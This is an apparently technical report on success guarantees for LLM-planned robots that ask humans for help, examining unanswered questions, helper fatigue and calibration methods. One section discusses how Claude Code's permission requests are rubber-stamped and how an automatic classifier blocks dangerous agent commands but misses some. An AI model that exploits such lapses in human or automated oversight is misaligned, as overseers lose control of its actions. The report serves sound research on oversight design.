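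Guessing may still be better than stopping when helpers rarely answer. If silence is random and more than about 46% of its questions go unanswered, a kitchen robot that stops when nobody answers completes fewer tasks than one that never asks. The participants in the virtual office declined or ignored a larger share than that. A robot that guesses after the deadline avoids this problem, because at worst it does what it would have done without asking, only later. A designer could let the robot guess when an action is easy to undo, such as choosing a drawer, and have it stop before any action that could start a fire.

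### Asking someone else

A second helper raises the bound only by answering questions that the first one missed. If the second helper answers 80% of those in time, u falls from 0.20 to 0.04 and the kitchen bound rises to 82%. But if both helpers tend to be in the same meetings, the second may answer only 40%, which gives a bound of 77%. Wrong answers may also become more likely, because the second helper may not know which bowl to heat.

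Rosenthal and Veloso worked out when the robot CoBot should give up on one helper and look for another. CoBot waits at the lift first, because people there are about to press the button anyway. Its waiting time is based on a puzzle about a skier who does not know how often they will ski. The skier should rent skis until the rent adds up to the price of a pair, and then buy. In the same way, CoBot waits for about as long as it would take to fetch someone from an office, then goes to fetch them. If fetching takes three minutes, the whole search takes at most about six, twice as long as fetching someone immediately. Rosenthal and Veloso also tried modelling the arrivals at the lift as random, but under that model the robot never left.

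CoBot then picks the office with the lowest expected cost, based on the distance, the chance that the person is in and free, and how often and how recently it has asked that person before. In a simulation with 28 offices, a robot that went straight to the offices nearly always found help in under three minutes. A robot using CoBot's combined rule took longer, but it visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one. Unlike KnowNo's procedure, the search always ends, because the robot reports failure when it has no offices left to try. However, the search has no guaranteed success rate.

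### Doing another part of the task

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner, HERACLEs, that looks for other work before it asks a person. The user writes a mission as short sub-tasks in ordinary language and connects them with temporal logic, a formal notation for order and alternatives. In one mission, the robot has to take a pen to location D, but only after taking a drink or an apple to location E. A symbolic planner, a conventional program that follows the formula exactly, chooses the next sub-task. A language model then chooses the actions, such as going to a place or picking something up.

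HERACLEs builds a prediction set for each action, much as KnowNo does. Suppose the set for "deliver a drink" contains two actions. The robot marks the sub-task as uncertain instead of asking a person, and the symbolic planner replaces it with "deliver an apple". If the sets for the new sub-task contain one action each, the robot continues without anyone having to answer. The robot shows the set to a person only if the symbolic planner has no alternative, and the person then picks the correct action or halts the robot. The robot needed this help in a demonstration where it had to bring a drink to the same place twice and found both water and Coke.

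Switching sub-tasks can make the question unnecessary when the mission offers a choice, as with the drink and the apple, but can only postpone it when every sub-task is compulsory. HERACLEs sends the question only when it has run out of other work, so the delay doesn't give the person more time to answer. A robot would make better use of a slow helper if it sent the question at once and did the other sub-tasks while it waited.

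Theorem 4.2 states that HERACLEs completes at least a fraction 1 − α of missions (α is ε in this report), provided that the symbolic planner finds a solution whenever there is one and the robot's movements never fail. The proof also assumes "users who faithfully provide help" when a set contains several actions. Wang and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations, but it does not appear in the theorem. The two remarks after the theorem discuss faulty movements and missions that differ from the calibration data, but not absent users. The published algorithm reports failure if an obstacle blocks a sub-task and there is no alternative, but it has no next step if the user doesn't answer. Its guarantee therefore needs the same deadline correction as KnowNo's.

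Switching also creates a gap in the proof. The calibration assumes that each mission has exactly one correct plan, but the pen mission can begin with the drink or the apple. If the calibrated plan uses the drink, its coverage does not extend to the actions for delivering the apple. KnowNo has the same problem when a helper's acceptable answer takes the robot off the calibrated plan, but here the symbolic planner causes it. The proof treats a successful switch as an ordinary run in which every set contains one action, and does not show that coverage carries over. Including switches in the calibration runs is awkward because the robot's decision to switch depends on the threshold those runs set. A designer could avoid this circularity by using separate data to fix the switching rule in advance.

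HERACLEs does ask for help much less often than KnowNo. At a target of 90%, its help rate was 9% with one language model and 20% with another, compared with 81% and 67% for KnowNo on the same missions. Its plans were correct in 93% and 91% of missions. However, Wang and colleagues do not say whether the help rate is per action or per mission, which greatly affects how much unanswered questions lower the bound. If a fifth of questions go unanswered and the robot asks one question in 9% of missions, the bound falls by less than two points. If it instead asks on 9% of actions, a mission with four sub-tasks of seven actions each would involve about 2.5 questions, and the bound would fall from 90% to 40%.

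Most of the reduction may come from splitting the mission into short sub-tasks rather than from switching between them. Wang and colleagues wrote the same mission, four compulsory deliveries, in four ways. The help rate was 10% when the mission was written as four separate sub-tasks and 85% when it was written as a single long one. Switching could only postpone questions in this mission, so it can't explain the difference.

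### Why silence is rarely random

In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) give each potential helper an availability, the chance that the person answers before the robot stops waiting, and an accuracy, the chance that an answer is correct. For a single helper, u, the chance that no answer comes in time, is one minus the availability. If no answer comes, the robot takes the best action that doesn't involve asking. In a test with two simulated helpers who answered 70% and 40% of the time, the robot estimated these rates at 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs.

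Their test also shows why a guess after silence can be worse than the same guess before the question. The robot is unsure which of two helpers' offices it has reached. After one of its possible first moves, it is 75% sure that it is with the helper who answers 70% of the time. If it asks and hears nothing, its confidence should fall to 60% by Bayes' rule, because silence is twice as likely in the other office (60% against 30%). A guess that suits only the more responsive helper's office is therefore right 75% of the time before the question, but only 60% of the time after the silence.

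In a home or an office, the same circumstances can make a task harder and leave people less time to help. In a kitchen, the hour before dinner may bring a crowded counter, hasty instructions and a user with no time for questions. Nanavati and colleagues gave participants some tasks with no time limit, some with barely enough time to help the robot as well, and some with barely enough time for their own work. The less time people had, the less often they helped. Some helped only in their free time, while others helped even when it risked making them late.

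Suppose that half of the kitchen robot's tasks come at such busy times, when it asks for help in 90% of tasks and 35% of its questions go unanswered. At quiet times it asks in 44% of tasks, and only 5% of its questions go unanswered (all four figures are invented). A designer who sends test questions evenly across busy and quiet times finds u = 20%. The average help rate is 67%, so the bound appears to be 71.6%. But most of the robot's real questions come at busy times, so the true unanswered share is 25% and the bound is 68%. At busy times alone, unanswered questions lower the bound by 31.5 points, which would leave 53.5% if coverage stayed at 85%. That isn't guaranteed, because coverage is an average over all tasks.

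A designer therefore has to measure u, like w, on the requests the robot actually makes. If 20 of 100 such requests go unanswered, the 95% upper limit for u is about 28%, which gives a bound of 66% if the help rate is known. Unanswered requests also provide no labels, so a robot that recalibrates from its helpers' answers learns least about situations where the helpers are absent.

The estimate for guessing would also fall if the unanswered questions were the harder ones. The top option might then be right in 25% of them instead of 43%. In that case, guessing would complete about 3 more tasks per 100 and cause 10 wrong actions.

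## Does frequent asking change how people answer?

The corrections so far assume that the helper error rate w and the unanswered share u are fixed, so a designer can measure them once. But a user who gets a question in two out of three tasks may start answering without reading, or stop answering. In that case w and u depend on the help rate, and adjusting the robot's threshold changes them too.

### How many questions are unnecessary

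A good planner should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous, so a high help rate does not show that a robot asks too much. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore also reports an over-ask rate, the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain. A robot adds to this rate if it hears "Bring me a Coke", sees only one Coke and still asks.

Their own planner is designed to recognize ambiguity before it scores any options. The designer first gives a language model 400 example tasks with the valid options marked, and the model explains in writing why they are valid. For each new instruction, the software adds the three most similar examples and their explanations to the planner's prompt. The planner reasons about the new task in the same way and then scores its options. The remaining steps are KnowNo's calibration. Because the planner assigns more confidence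 to the correct options, the cut-off ends up higher and fewer wrong options pass it.

Liang and colleagues compared the two planners on kitchen tasks like KnowNo's and on a second set with more safety hazards. Each test had 200 tasks, with one decision each, and a target success rate of 85%.

| Tasks and language model | Planner | Help rate (per task) | Over-ask rate | Sets with the user's choice |
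|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 74.5% | 61.9% | 83.0% |
| | Introspective | 59.5% | 11.1% | 85.0% |
| Kitchen, GPT-4 | KnowNo | 72.0% | 47.6% | 83.0% |
| | Introspective | 60.5% | 3.2% | 83.0% |
| Kitchen with hazards, GPT-4 | KnowNo | 77.5% | 51.3% | 84.5% |
| | Introspective | 63.0% | 6.4% | 87.5% |

The last column is what the paper calls the success rate. It measures coverage, and no person answered any of the questions.

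The over-ask rates for the ordinary kitchen tasks are consistent with a test set of 200 tasks, 63 of them unambiguous. That would mean that with GPT-4, KnowNo asked 144 questions, 30 of them unnecessary, and the introspective planner asked 121, 2 of them unnecessary. The planner also asked slightly more often than KnowNo when the instruction was ambiguous (119 times against 114). The same calculation fails for the tasks with hazards because the published rates contradict each other. They imply 122 ambiguous tasks, yet one variant of the planner asked 135 questions, supposedly none of them unnecessary.

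If the helper's error rate stays fixed at w = 0.10, cutting the help rate from 72% to 60.5% of tasks raises the success bound only from 77.8% to 79.0%. The reason to avoid unnecessary questions must therefore be that they take up the helper's time or affect how the helper answers other questions.

Unnecessary questions might also be more common in a home than in these tests, because about two-thirds of the test instructions are ambiguous. If only one instruction in ten were ambiguous, and both planners kept the same thresholds and the same rates of asking on clear and ambiguous instructions, KnowNo would ask in about 51% of tasks, and 84% of its questions would be unnecessary. The introspective planner would ask in about 12% of tasks. Recalibrating on the clearer instructions would probably narrow the gap between the planners.

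*CoFineLLM* reduces the number of questions by changing the language model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for putting more confidence in the correct action. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty when both the correct action and a wrong one pass the cut-off. The penalty is proportional to how far the wrong action with the highest confidence exceeds the cut-off. In the bowl example, the metal bowl has a confidence of 0.41 and the cut-off is 0.21, so the difference is 0.20. If the correct action falls below the cut-off, the penalty is practically zero, so the model first learns to favor the correct action and only then to exclude wrong ones. The cut-off shifts as the model learns, and the training program recalculates it at intervals.

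The missions take place in a small grid world and have instructions such as "pick up the yellow ball". The model was trained for a 95% target and then tested at four targets.

| Coverage target | Steps with a question, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps with a question, *CoFineLLM* | Missions with a question, *CoFineLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 29.7% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 50.2% |
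| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 61.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning, since the untrained model asked at every step. The extra penalty helps most at lenient targets and very little at 96%. The questions in this experiment also differ in kind from KnowNo's. A competent planner would know whether to turn left or go forward to reach a yellow ball, so nearly all of these questions are unnecessary in Liang and colleagues' sense.

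### What people do when the questions keep coming

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, varied how often a robot asked questions. Each of 24 people taught four simple concepts to Simon, a robot with a head, arms and a torso. To teach "house", a pink triangle on top of a square, the teacher put two paper shapes on the table and told Simon whether they formed a house. In the first session Simon never asked anything. The order of the other three sessions varied. In one, Simon asked for a particular example after every label. In another, it asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, and in another, only when the teacher invited questions. The teachers knew they could ignore a request.

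Some of the people teaching the robot Simon felt "bombarded" by its constant questions, and they rated their control over the teaching lower than in any other session. They still preferred a robot that asked questions to one that never did. Simon learned better with questions, but how often it asked made no significant difference to what it learned.

People answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than in the two sessions when it asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. Simon could only ask the teacher to swap one shape at a time, so it sometimes needed an uninformative example on the way to a useful one, and this happened more often when it asked rarely. Teachers noticed these questions and declined them, which may partly explain the result. Among the informative questions alone, teachers declined a larger share when Simon asked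 constantly, as the researchers had predicted.

This experiment supports a link between frequency and unanswered questions only when useful questions are separated from useless ones. It measured whether people answered, not whether they answered correctly, and each person taught the robot for a few short sessions. One teacher, commenting on the constant questions, said teaching was "really easy because I didn't have to think," which hints at how errors could arise.

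Later work examined the order of the questions. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (*Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, 2019) argue that a robot that always asks the question most useful to itself can slow its teacher down or cause more mistakes, because consecutive questions may be unrelated. In their study, 26 people taught a small humanoid robot that either asked in this way, tried to keep the teacher's workload low, or did some of both. The mixed strategy was a good compromise between what the robot learned and how hard the teachers found the work. Asking can also make teaching more pleasant, as it did in a case study by Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (*Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience*) in which the learner chose its own examples.

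The largest numbers come from software agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To test whether people were reading the requests, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving it had no consequences, and the testers did not know which behaviour the study was about.

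People refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits the idea that frequent asking wears down attention, but Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned how many requests a tester saw before the planted one. People who approve everything at once may get through more requests. The failure rate was also high from the start, with 83% of testers missing the command. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic check that replaces the requests.

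The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often, but they also contain more to disagree with, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to frequency.

Many users turn off some or all of the questions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (commands typed to the operating system), and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the program approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share grows with experience.

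Experience may also improve supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same usage study that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, although The Decoder calls the increase small. These users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may work well for software, where a user can often undo a mistake. But KnowNo's proof requires an answer before the robot acts, so its guarantee doesn't count a correction made after the robot has put the metal bowl in the microwave.

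### What a tired helper does to the guarantee

A helper's fatigue doesn't affect coverage, because the robot builds the prediction set before anyone reads the question. It does weaken the inference from coverage to success, by an amount that depends on what habit of answering the helper has developed.

Suppose the robot lists its options from most to least confident, and the user has got used to taking the first one. If the kitchen robot's user always did this, the robot would act as if it had never asked. It planned correctly in 62% of tasks without asking, against 87% with perfect help. If the user answers a share a of the questions by reflex, regardless of difficulty, the success rate is about (87 − 25a)%. With a = 0.3 it is 79.5%, and the user would still be answering 67 questions per 100 tasks. Shuffling the options would break the habit of taking the robot's top choice, but a reflex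 answer would then be a random choice, which is usually worse.

A habit of approving has a different effect. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment corresponds to a prediction set without the correct option. Tasks with such sets already count as failures within ε, so a helper who never halts the robot does not change the success bound, but more of the failures end with a wrong action. The helper error rate w excludes these cases because it counts only questions whose options include the correct one.

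The average error rate can hide the problem even from a designer who counts every wrong approval. If one permission request in 1,000 is dangerous and the user approves 95% of the dangerous ones, fewer than one answer in 1,000 is a wrong approval.

A tired helper can reduce coverage in two indirect ways, the first of which is through new calibration labels. If the robot stores the user's answers and recalibrates on them, reflex answers have the same effect as labels from someone who defers to the planner, and the robot asks less. In the extreme case where every label is the planner's top-ranked option, coverage of what the user wants could fall to about 62%, although the robot's records would still show 85%. Because the user gets fewer questions, they have little reason to complain until the robot makes a mistake, such as opening the wrong drawer.

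Frequent asking can also change the instructions users give. A user who is tired of the question "Top or middle drawer?" may start to specify "the top drawer" from the outset, which usually helps because the instruction is less ambiguous. Another user might learn that "put it in the usual place" triggers no question and start saying that, regardless of what the robot then does. In both cases, the new instructions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee does not hold until the designer recalibrates on instructions phrased the new way.

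### When the threshold changes the helper

An invented model shows what follows if errors grow with the number of questions. Suppose that the helper error rate is

w = 0.02 + 0.3h,

where h is the share of tasks in which the robot asks. A user who hardly ever gets a question is wrong 2% of the time, and a user who gets one in every task is wrong 32% of the time. Suppose also that stricter coverage targets lead to the help rates below. Only the middle one, 67%, is KnowNo's measured value.

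| Coverage target | Help rate (per task) | Helper error rate | Success bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.40 | 14.0% | 69.4% |
| 85% | 0.67 | 22.1% | 70.2% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 29.0% | 68.9% |

The strictest target gives the weakest bound. If the helper's error rate w were constant, raising a single-decision target from 85% to 95% would improve the bound unless the helper was wrong more than 43% of the time. Here it lowers the bound even at an error rate of 29%, because each additional question also makes all the other answers less reliable. The loss is w·h = 0.02h + 0.3h², so one more question per 100 tasks loses another 0.02 + 0.6h tasks. At a help rate of 67%, that is 0.42 of a task, almost twice the 0.22 expected from the error rate alone.

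The ranking depends on how steeply errors rise with more frequent asking. If the slope were below about 0.26 instead of 0.3, the 95% target would again beat the 85% target. A slope of 0.3 is steep. For the kitchen robot, an error rate of 22% would mean that the user takes the robot's first option unread more than half the time. None of the studies above gives a slope that a designer could use. Anthropic's figures show refusals falling by about 12 percentage points over a session, but they concern a different kind of answer and track refusals against the number of earlier requests, not the share of tasks with a question. If people get better with practice, the slope could even be negative, and more frequent asking would then reduce errors.

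In longer tasks, a much smaller effect would be enough to cancel the gain from asking more often. When the *CoFineLLM* planner's target rose from 85% to 95%, the share of correct plans with perfect help rose only from 97.0% to 98.7%, because the planner already far exceeded the lower target. The share of missions with a question rose from about 8% to 50%. If missions take about seven steps, which fits the published rates, this is an extra 0.6 questions per mission. A helper who gets more than about 3% of answers wrong would cancel the gain, even without getting tired.

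The feedback also misleads a designer who measures carefully but only at the current setting. In the invented example, the designer measures w = 22.1% at the 85% target and calculates that a 95% target would give a bound of 0.95 − 0.221 × 0.90 = 75.1%. After the switch, the bound is 68.9%. The designer measures again and finds w = 29%. At that error rate, returning to the 85% target appears to give only 65.6%, so the designer stays at 95%. But the 85% target would give 70.2% once the user's error rate fell back to 22.1%.

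Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*, a theory of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data its own use produces. They call a model performatively optimal if it does best after the data have changed in response to its use. A stable model need not be optimal. In the example, the 95% target is stable, but the 85% target is the best of the three. Repeated measuring and adjusting leads to the stable target. To find the best target, the designer has to run the robot at each one long enough for the user's habits to settle, and measure w each time.

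### Ways to ask less

Removing unnecessary questions is the most attractive remedy because it leaves the coverage target unchanged. In the invented model, replacing KnowNo with the introspective planner on the GPT-4 kitchen tasks raises the success bound from 68.0% to 72.8%, compared with a gain of about one point when w is constant. Cakmak and colleagues also recommend avoiding uninformative questions, but their reason is that such questions may weaken people's trust that answering is worth the effort. A better planner still cannot remove the questions that ambiguous instructions make necessary, and those could be harder for the helper to answer.

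A designer can also limit how often the robot asks. Suppose the kitchen robot may ask in only 40 of 100 tasks and has to carry out its top option in the 27 others where it would have asked. The user is then wrong 14% of the time instead of 22%, but the robot's guess fails in about 37% of the tasks that would have succeeded with perfect help. The estimated success rate is 69%, slightly less than the 70% without a limit. The limit helps only if the robot asks in the tasks where it most needs help. If only 15% of the 27 guesses went wrong, the success rate would be about 75%. Choosing when to ask this well requires confidence scores that separate good guesses from bad ones, which conformal prediction does not ensure. The designer would have to check the guesses on labelled tasks.

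Grouping questions reduces the number of interruptions but not the number of answers. KnowNo's food-sorting robot could ask about all three foods before it starts instead of stopping up to three times. This would lower w if people make mistakes because the robot keeps interrupting them, but w would stay the same or rise if they make mistakes because they have too many questions to read. Users' readiness to reject whole plans suggests that people read larger proposals, though a plan with ten steps also gives them ten places to overlook an error. Grouping works only when the later questions do not depend on the earlier answers. The robot would also have to build its prediction sets from the situations it expects rather than the ones it observes, so the designer would have to calibrate it on expected situations too.

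When the teachers in Simon's experiment compared the two sparser ways of asking, two-thirds preferred the one in which Simon waited for an invitation. A household robot that saved its questions until the user was free might get better answers, but more of them would come after the deadline.

Anthropic's replacement for permission requests is a second program that checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking about individual actions. In the experiment with the paid testers, the program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not depend on the length of the session.

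If a robot with a success bound asks only about dangerous actions, it can make fewer dangerous mistakes but fail more often overall. Suppose that 10 of the kitchen robot's 67 questions per 100 tasks concern a hazard, such as metal in the microwave, and that it guesses in the other 57 cases. In the invented model, asking so few questions lowers the user's error rate from 22% to 5%, so mistakes in the hazardous tasks fall from about 2.2 to 0.5 per 100 tasks. But the guesses cause about 21 failures, and the overall success rate drops to about 63%. Because that rate counts all failures equally, a designer who wants the robot to ask only when the stakes are high needs a separate limit on dangerous errors. The robot also has to recognize the hazard without help. Anthropic's program missed 11% of the planted commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production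 systems themselves.

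## Can a guarantee be made to cover the helper too?

The corrections so far subtract something from KnowNo's success bound for each way a helper can fall short. A designer can avoid these subtractions by treating the robot and its helper as one system and counting how often the two together get a task right.

### Testing robot and helper together

The designer keeps the planner, the threshold and the wording of the questions fixed while real users give the robot real tasks. A task succeeds if the user has what they wanted by the deadline. Otherwise it counts as a failure, whether the planner, the helper or the gripper caused it. If the tasks are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the designer can use it to infer the failure rate without conformal prediction.

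Suppose the robot and helper complete 19 tasks without a failure. If they succeeded only 85% of the time, the chance of this would be 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%. The designer can therefore claim a success rate of at least 85% with 95% confidence. Each failure would increase the number of tasks needed to support the same claim.

| Failures in the trial | Tasks needed to claim 85% | Tasks needed to claim 95% |
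|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 | 30 | 93 |
| 2 | 40 | 124 |
| 3 | 50 | 153 |

For any other result, the designer finds the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. With 20 failures in 100 tasks, this rate is 27.7%, so the trial supports a success rate of at least about 72% with 95% confidence. Estimating the helper error rate and the help rate separately gave a success rate of 73% for the kitchen robot, but with only 89% confidence and no allowance for silence, mistaken labels or clumsy movements.

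The designer has to choose the number of tasks in advance. A designer who plans 19 tasks but extends the trial to 30 after one failure and to 40 after a second would pass a system with a true success rate of 85% about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A good robot can also fail a short trial. A system that succeeds in 95% of tasks has only a 38% chance of completing 19 without a failure. If the true success rate is 90%, the designer needs nearly 300 tasks for an 80% chance of being able to claim 85%. KnowNo's kitchen robot would be very unlikely to meet that standard, since it completed only 76% of its tasks even with perfect help.

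Independence is harder to arrange with people than with calibration scenarios. Suppose ten users give the robot ten tasks each and every task succeeds. If the 100 tasks are independent, this result supports a success rate of at least 97%. But each user's tasks may tend to succeed or fail together, for example because one person always describes the table from their own side and another never does. In that case, the trial may contain little more information than ten successful tasks, which support a rate of only at least 74%.

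Giving each of 100 people a single task would solve this problem, but nobody would use the robot long enough to get tired of its questions. A designer could instead leave a robot in each of 19 homes for a month and score one randomly chosen task from each home's last week. If all 19 succeed, the 85% claim applies to people who have lived with the robot.

The claim also depends on future users resembling those in the trial. If only nine in ten do, the bound falls from 85% to 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%. A new planner or a new way of phrasing questions requires a new trial.

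### Why old labels cannot replace the trial

A designer with a calibration set can test any threshold in software. The label for the bowl scenario is "plastic bowl in the microwave" whatever the robot shows, so the software only has to check whether that option passes the new threshold. A user's recorded answer is harder to reuse, because someone who chose the plastic bowl from a list of two might have chosen something else from a list of five.

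Changing the cut-off adds or removes options in order of the planner's confidence. With five options, a scenario can therefore lead to at most four different questions, listing the top two, three, four or five. A person who has answered one of them already knows the scenario and can't answer the others afresh. To cover every cut-off by testing every list, the designer would need different people for each list.

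Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built their collection of human answers this way, gathering about ten answers for every set that any threshold could produce for a photograph. The study cost £7,150. Its participants needed no special training and each task took seconds, whereas a robot would need several minutes for each task.

### Using one answer for several thresholds

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez show how to manage with fewer answers by assuming that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. They also assume that someone who misses the right label would have missed it in a larger set. They call this counterfactual monotonicity because it concerns what the same person would have done on the same occasion with a different set.

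Suppose the robot can list up to five actions, the correct action is its second choice, and it shows the helper its top three. A list with only the top choice would have failed, because that action is wrong. If the helper picks the correct action, the designer can infer that a list of the top two would also have worked. If the helper picks a wrong one, the designer can infer that lists of four and five would have failed too. From one answer, the designer can therefore work out the results for three or four of the five possible lists.

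The algorithm starts with all the thresholds that the calibration set allows, 120 in this study. It shows a person the set for the middle threshold and, from the answer, infers the result for at least half of the thresholds. For the next photograph, it uses the middle of the remaining thresholds. About seven answers give every threshold one result, while testing each threshold separately would take 120. The algorithm drops a threshold once its upper confidence limit is below another threshold's lower limit.

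Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replayed their participants' answers on 1,080 photographs. The algorithms that used these inferences lost less accuracy while searching for the best threshold than ordinary search algorithms did. They also did better than versions that used only inferences requiring no assumption, such as that nobody can pick a label missing from the set.

No experiment can confirm the assumption directly, since it would have to put the same person in the same situation twice. People in the study did better on average with smaller sets, but this supports only a weaker version of the assumption. To see how much depends on the assumption, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled the right and wrong answers for a photograph among the sets that contained its correct label. Even when they did this for every photograph, one of the algorithms chose a threshold with an accuracy only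 3.8% below the best. But shuffling only removes the effect of set size, so it does not test what happens if people do better with larger sets.

A longer list could help a robot's user. Someone who reads "put the cup in the bin on the right" may not notice that the robot means its own right. If the list also contains "put the cup in the bin on your right", the difference is easy to see. The assumption also leaves out fatigue, because we can't tell from a user's answer when questions are few how the same user would answer after many.

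Even where the assumption holds, the theorem only limits how much total accuracy the algorithm loses compared with always using the best threshold. It sets no minimum for the accuracy of that threshold. If the best threshold gives 70% success, the algorithm will find it, but the robot will still fail in 30% of tasks. The theorem also assumes that tasks and answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the algorithm must be given the right answer after each task. A designer could use this method to choose a threshold, then certify it with a fresh trial of robot and helper.

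### When larger sets can do harm

A more ambitious plan is to build the helper's mistakes into the calibration itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalize conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss. For each calibration scenario i and each setting λ, where a higher λ gives larger sets, the designer records a loss Lᵢ(λ) of at most B. The method picks the smallest λ for which

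(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next scenario is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct option and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same threshold as KnowNo's.

Defining the loss as 1 whenever the task fails with a real helper could give a success bound that covers the helper, but the proof needs two conditions that people may not meet. The loss must never rise as the sets grow, and with the largest sets it must be at most α in every scenario. Coverage meets both conditions, because adding options cannot remove the correct one and the full list always contains it. A person who picks the right bowl from two options but the wrong one from five breaks the first condition, and anyone who errs even once with the full list breaks the second.

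Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the first condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the designer chose. This can happen because, when the designer tries many thresholds, a bad one may pass by luck. Suppose a robot and its helper fail in 20% of tasks at each of 50 thresholds, and the designer tries each threshold on 100 tasks. For a tolerated failure rate of 15%, the formula accepts a threshold with 14 failures or fewer. Each threshold has an 8% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 98%, and the designer would then promise an 85% success rate for a system that achieves 80%.

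This cannot happen with coverage. If larger sets only help, the results at different thresholds rise and fall together, so trying many thresholds does not give the designer many separate chances to get a good result by luck.

The same paper offers a repair in which the designer replaces the loss for each scenario and setting with the worst loss at that setting or any larger one, which makes it monotone. For a robot, a task would count as a failure at two options if the helper went wrong with two, three, four or five options. The designer therefore needs the helper's answer to every list, and the adjusted loss is pessimistic. If helpers err on 10% of full lists, the adjusted failure rate is at least 10% at every threshold. The repair also leaves the second condition in place. A designer who only wants to limit wrong actions could meet that condition by adding a last setting at which the robot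 always stops, but the robot would complete no tasks at that setting.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out what the original formula still guarantees when the loss can rise. They assume independent scenarios and m candidate settings, and relax the second condition so that only the average loss at the last setting has to be at most α. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss then exceeds α by no more than

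√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

With ten thresholds and 400 scenarios, this comes to 7.1 percentage points, so calibrating for 85% success guarantees about 78%. The designer would need about 20,000 scenarios to reduce the excess to one point. The bound grows slowly with the number of thresholds, but Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that no better analysis of this formula could show the excess shrinking at a faster rate.

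### Testing every threshold separately

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) needs neither condition. For each candidate threshold, the designer starts from the hypothesis that its failure rate is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject this hypothesis. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the test can be the same binomial calculation as in a trial with one threshold. Each additional threshold is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so the designer has to make the tests stricter. With probability 1 − δ, every threshold that passes then meets the target, and the designer can pick the one with which the robot asks the fewest questions.

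The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and δ = 5%, each must pass at the 0.5% level. A trial of 100 tasks then supports 85% success with at most 6 failures, compared with 8 for a single threshold fixed in advance. For a target of 95%, 100 tasks without a failure are not quite enough, and the designer needs 104 such tasks. People's answers depend on the set, so each threshold needs its own tasks. At 100 tasks each, ten thresholds need 1,000.

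Testing the thresholds in a fixed order needs less data. The designer starts with the most promising one, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. The order must not depend on the test data. The threshold with the largest sets is the obvious first choice for coverage, but it may be one of the worst with a human helper. A small pilot study with other users could suggest a better order. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, with δ divided among them, when the best region is unclear.

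The method can control more than one kind of loss at once. A designer could require the robot to complete at least 85% of tasks and take a wrong action in at most 2%, so that the permitted failures are mostly halts. Showing that the robot meets the second requirement with 95% confidence takes at least 149 tasks, even if only one threshold is tested and no wrong actions occur. As with a single-threshold trial, the proof assumes that the tasks are independent and come from the same source as future ones, so the designer has to find trial users who resemble future users.

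A designer can also limit the guarantee to tasks in which the helper plays no part. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies models that act when their confidence is above a cut-off and abstain otherwise. The guarantee limits the share of errors among the cases where the model acts. This share is not monotone in the cut-off, but Angelopoulos shows that it exceeds its target only slightly if removing one scenario from the calibration data hardly moves the cut-off.

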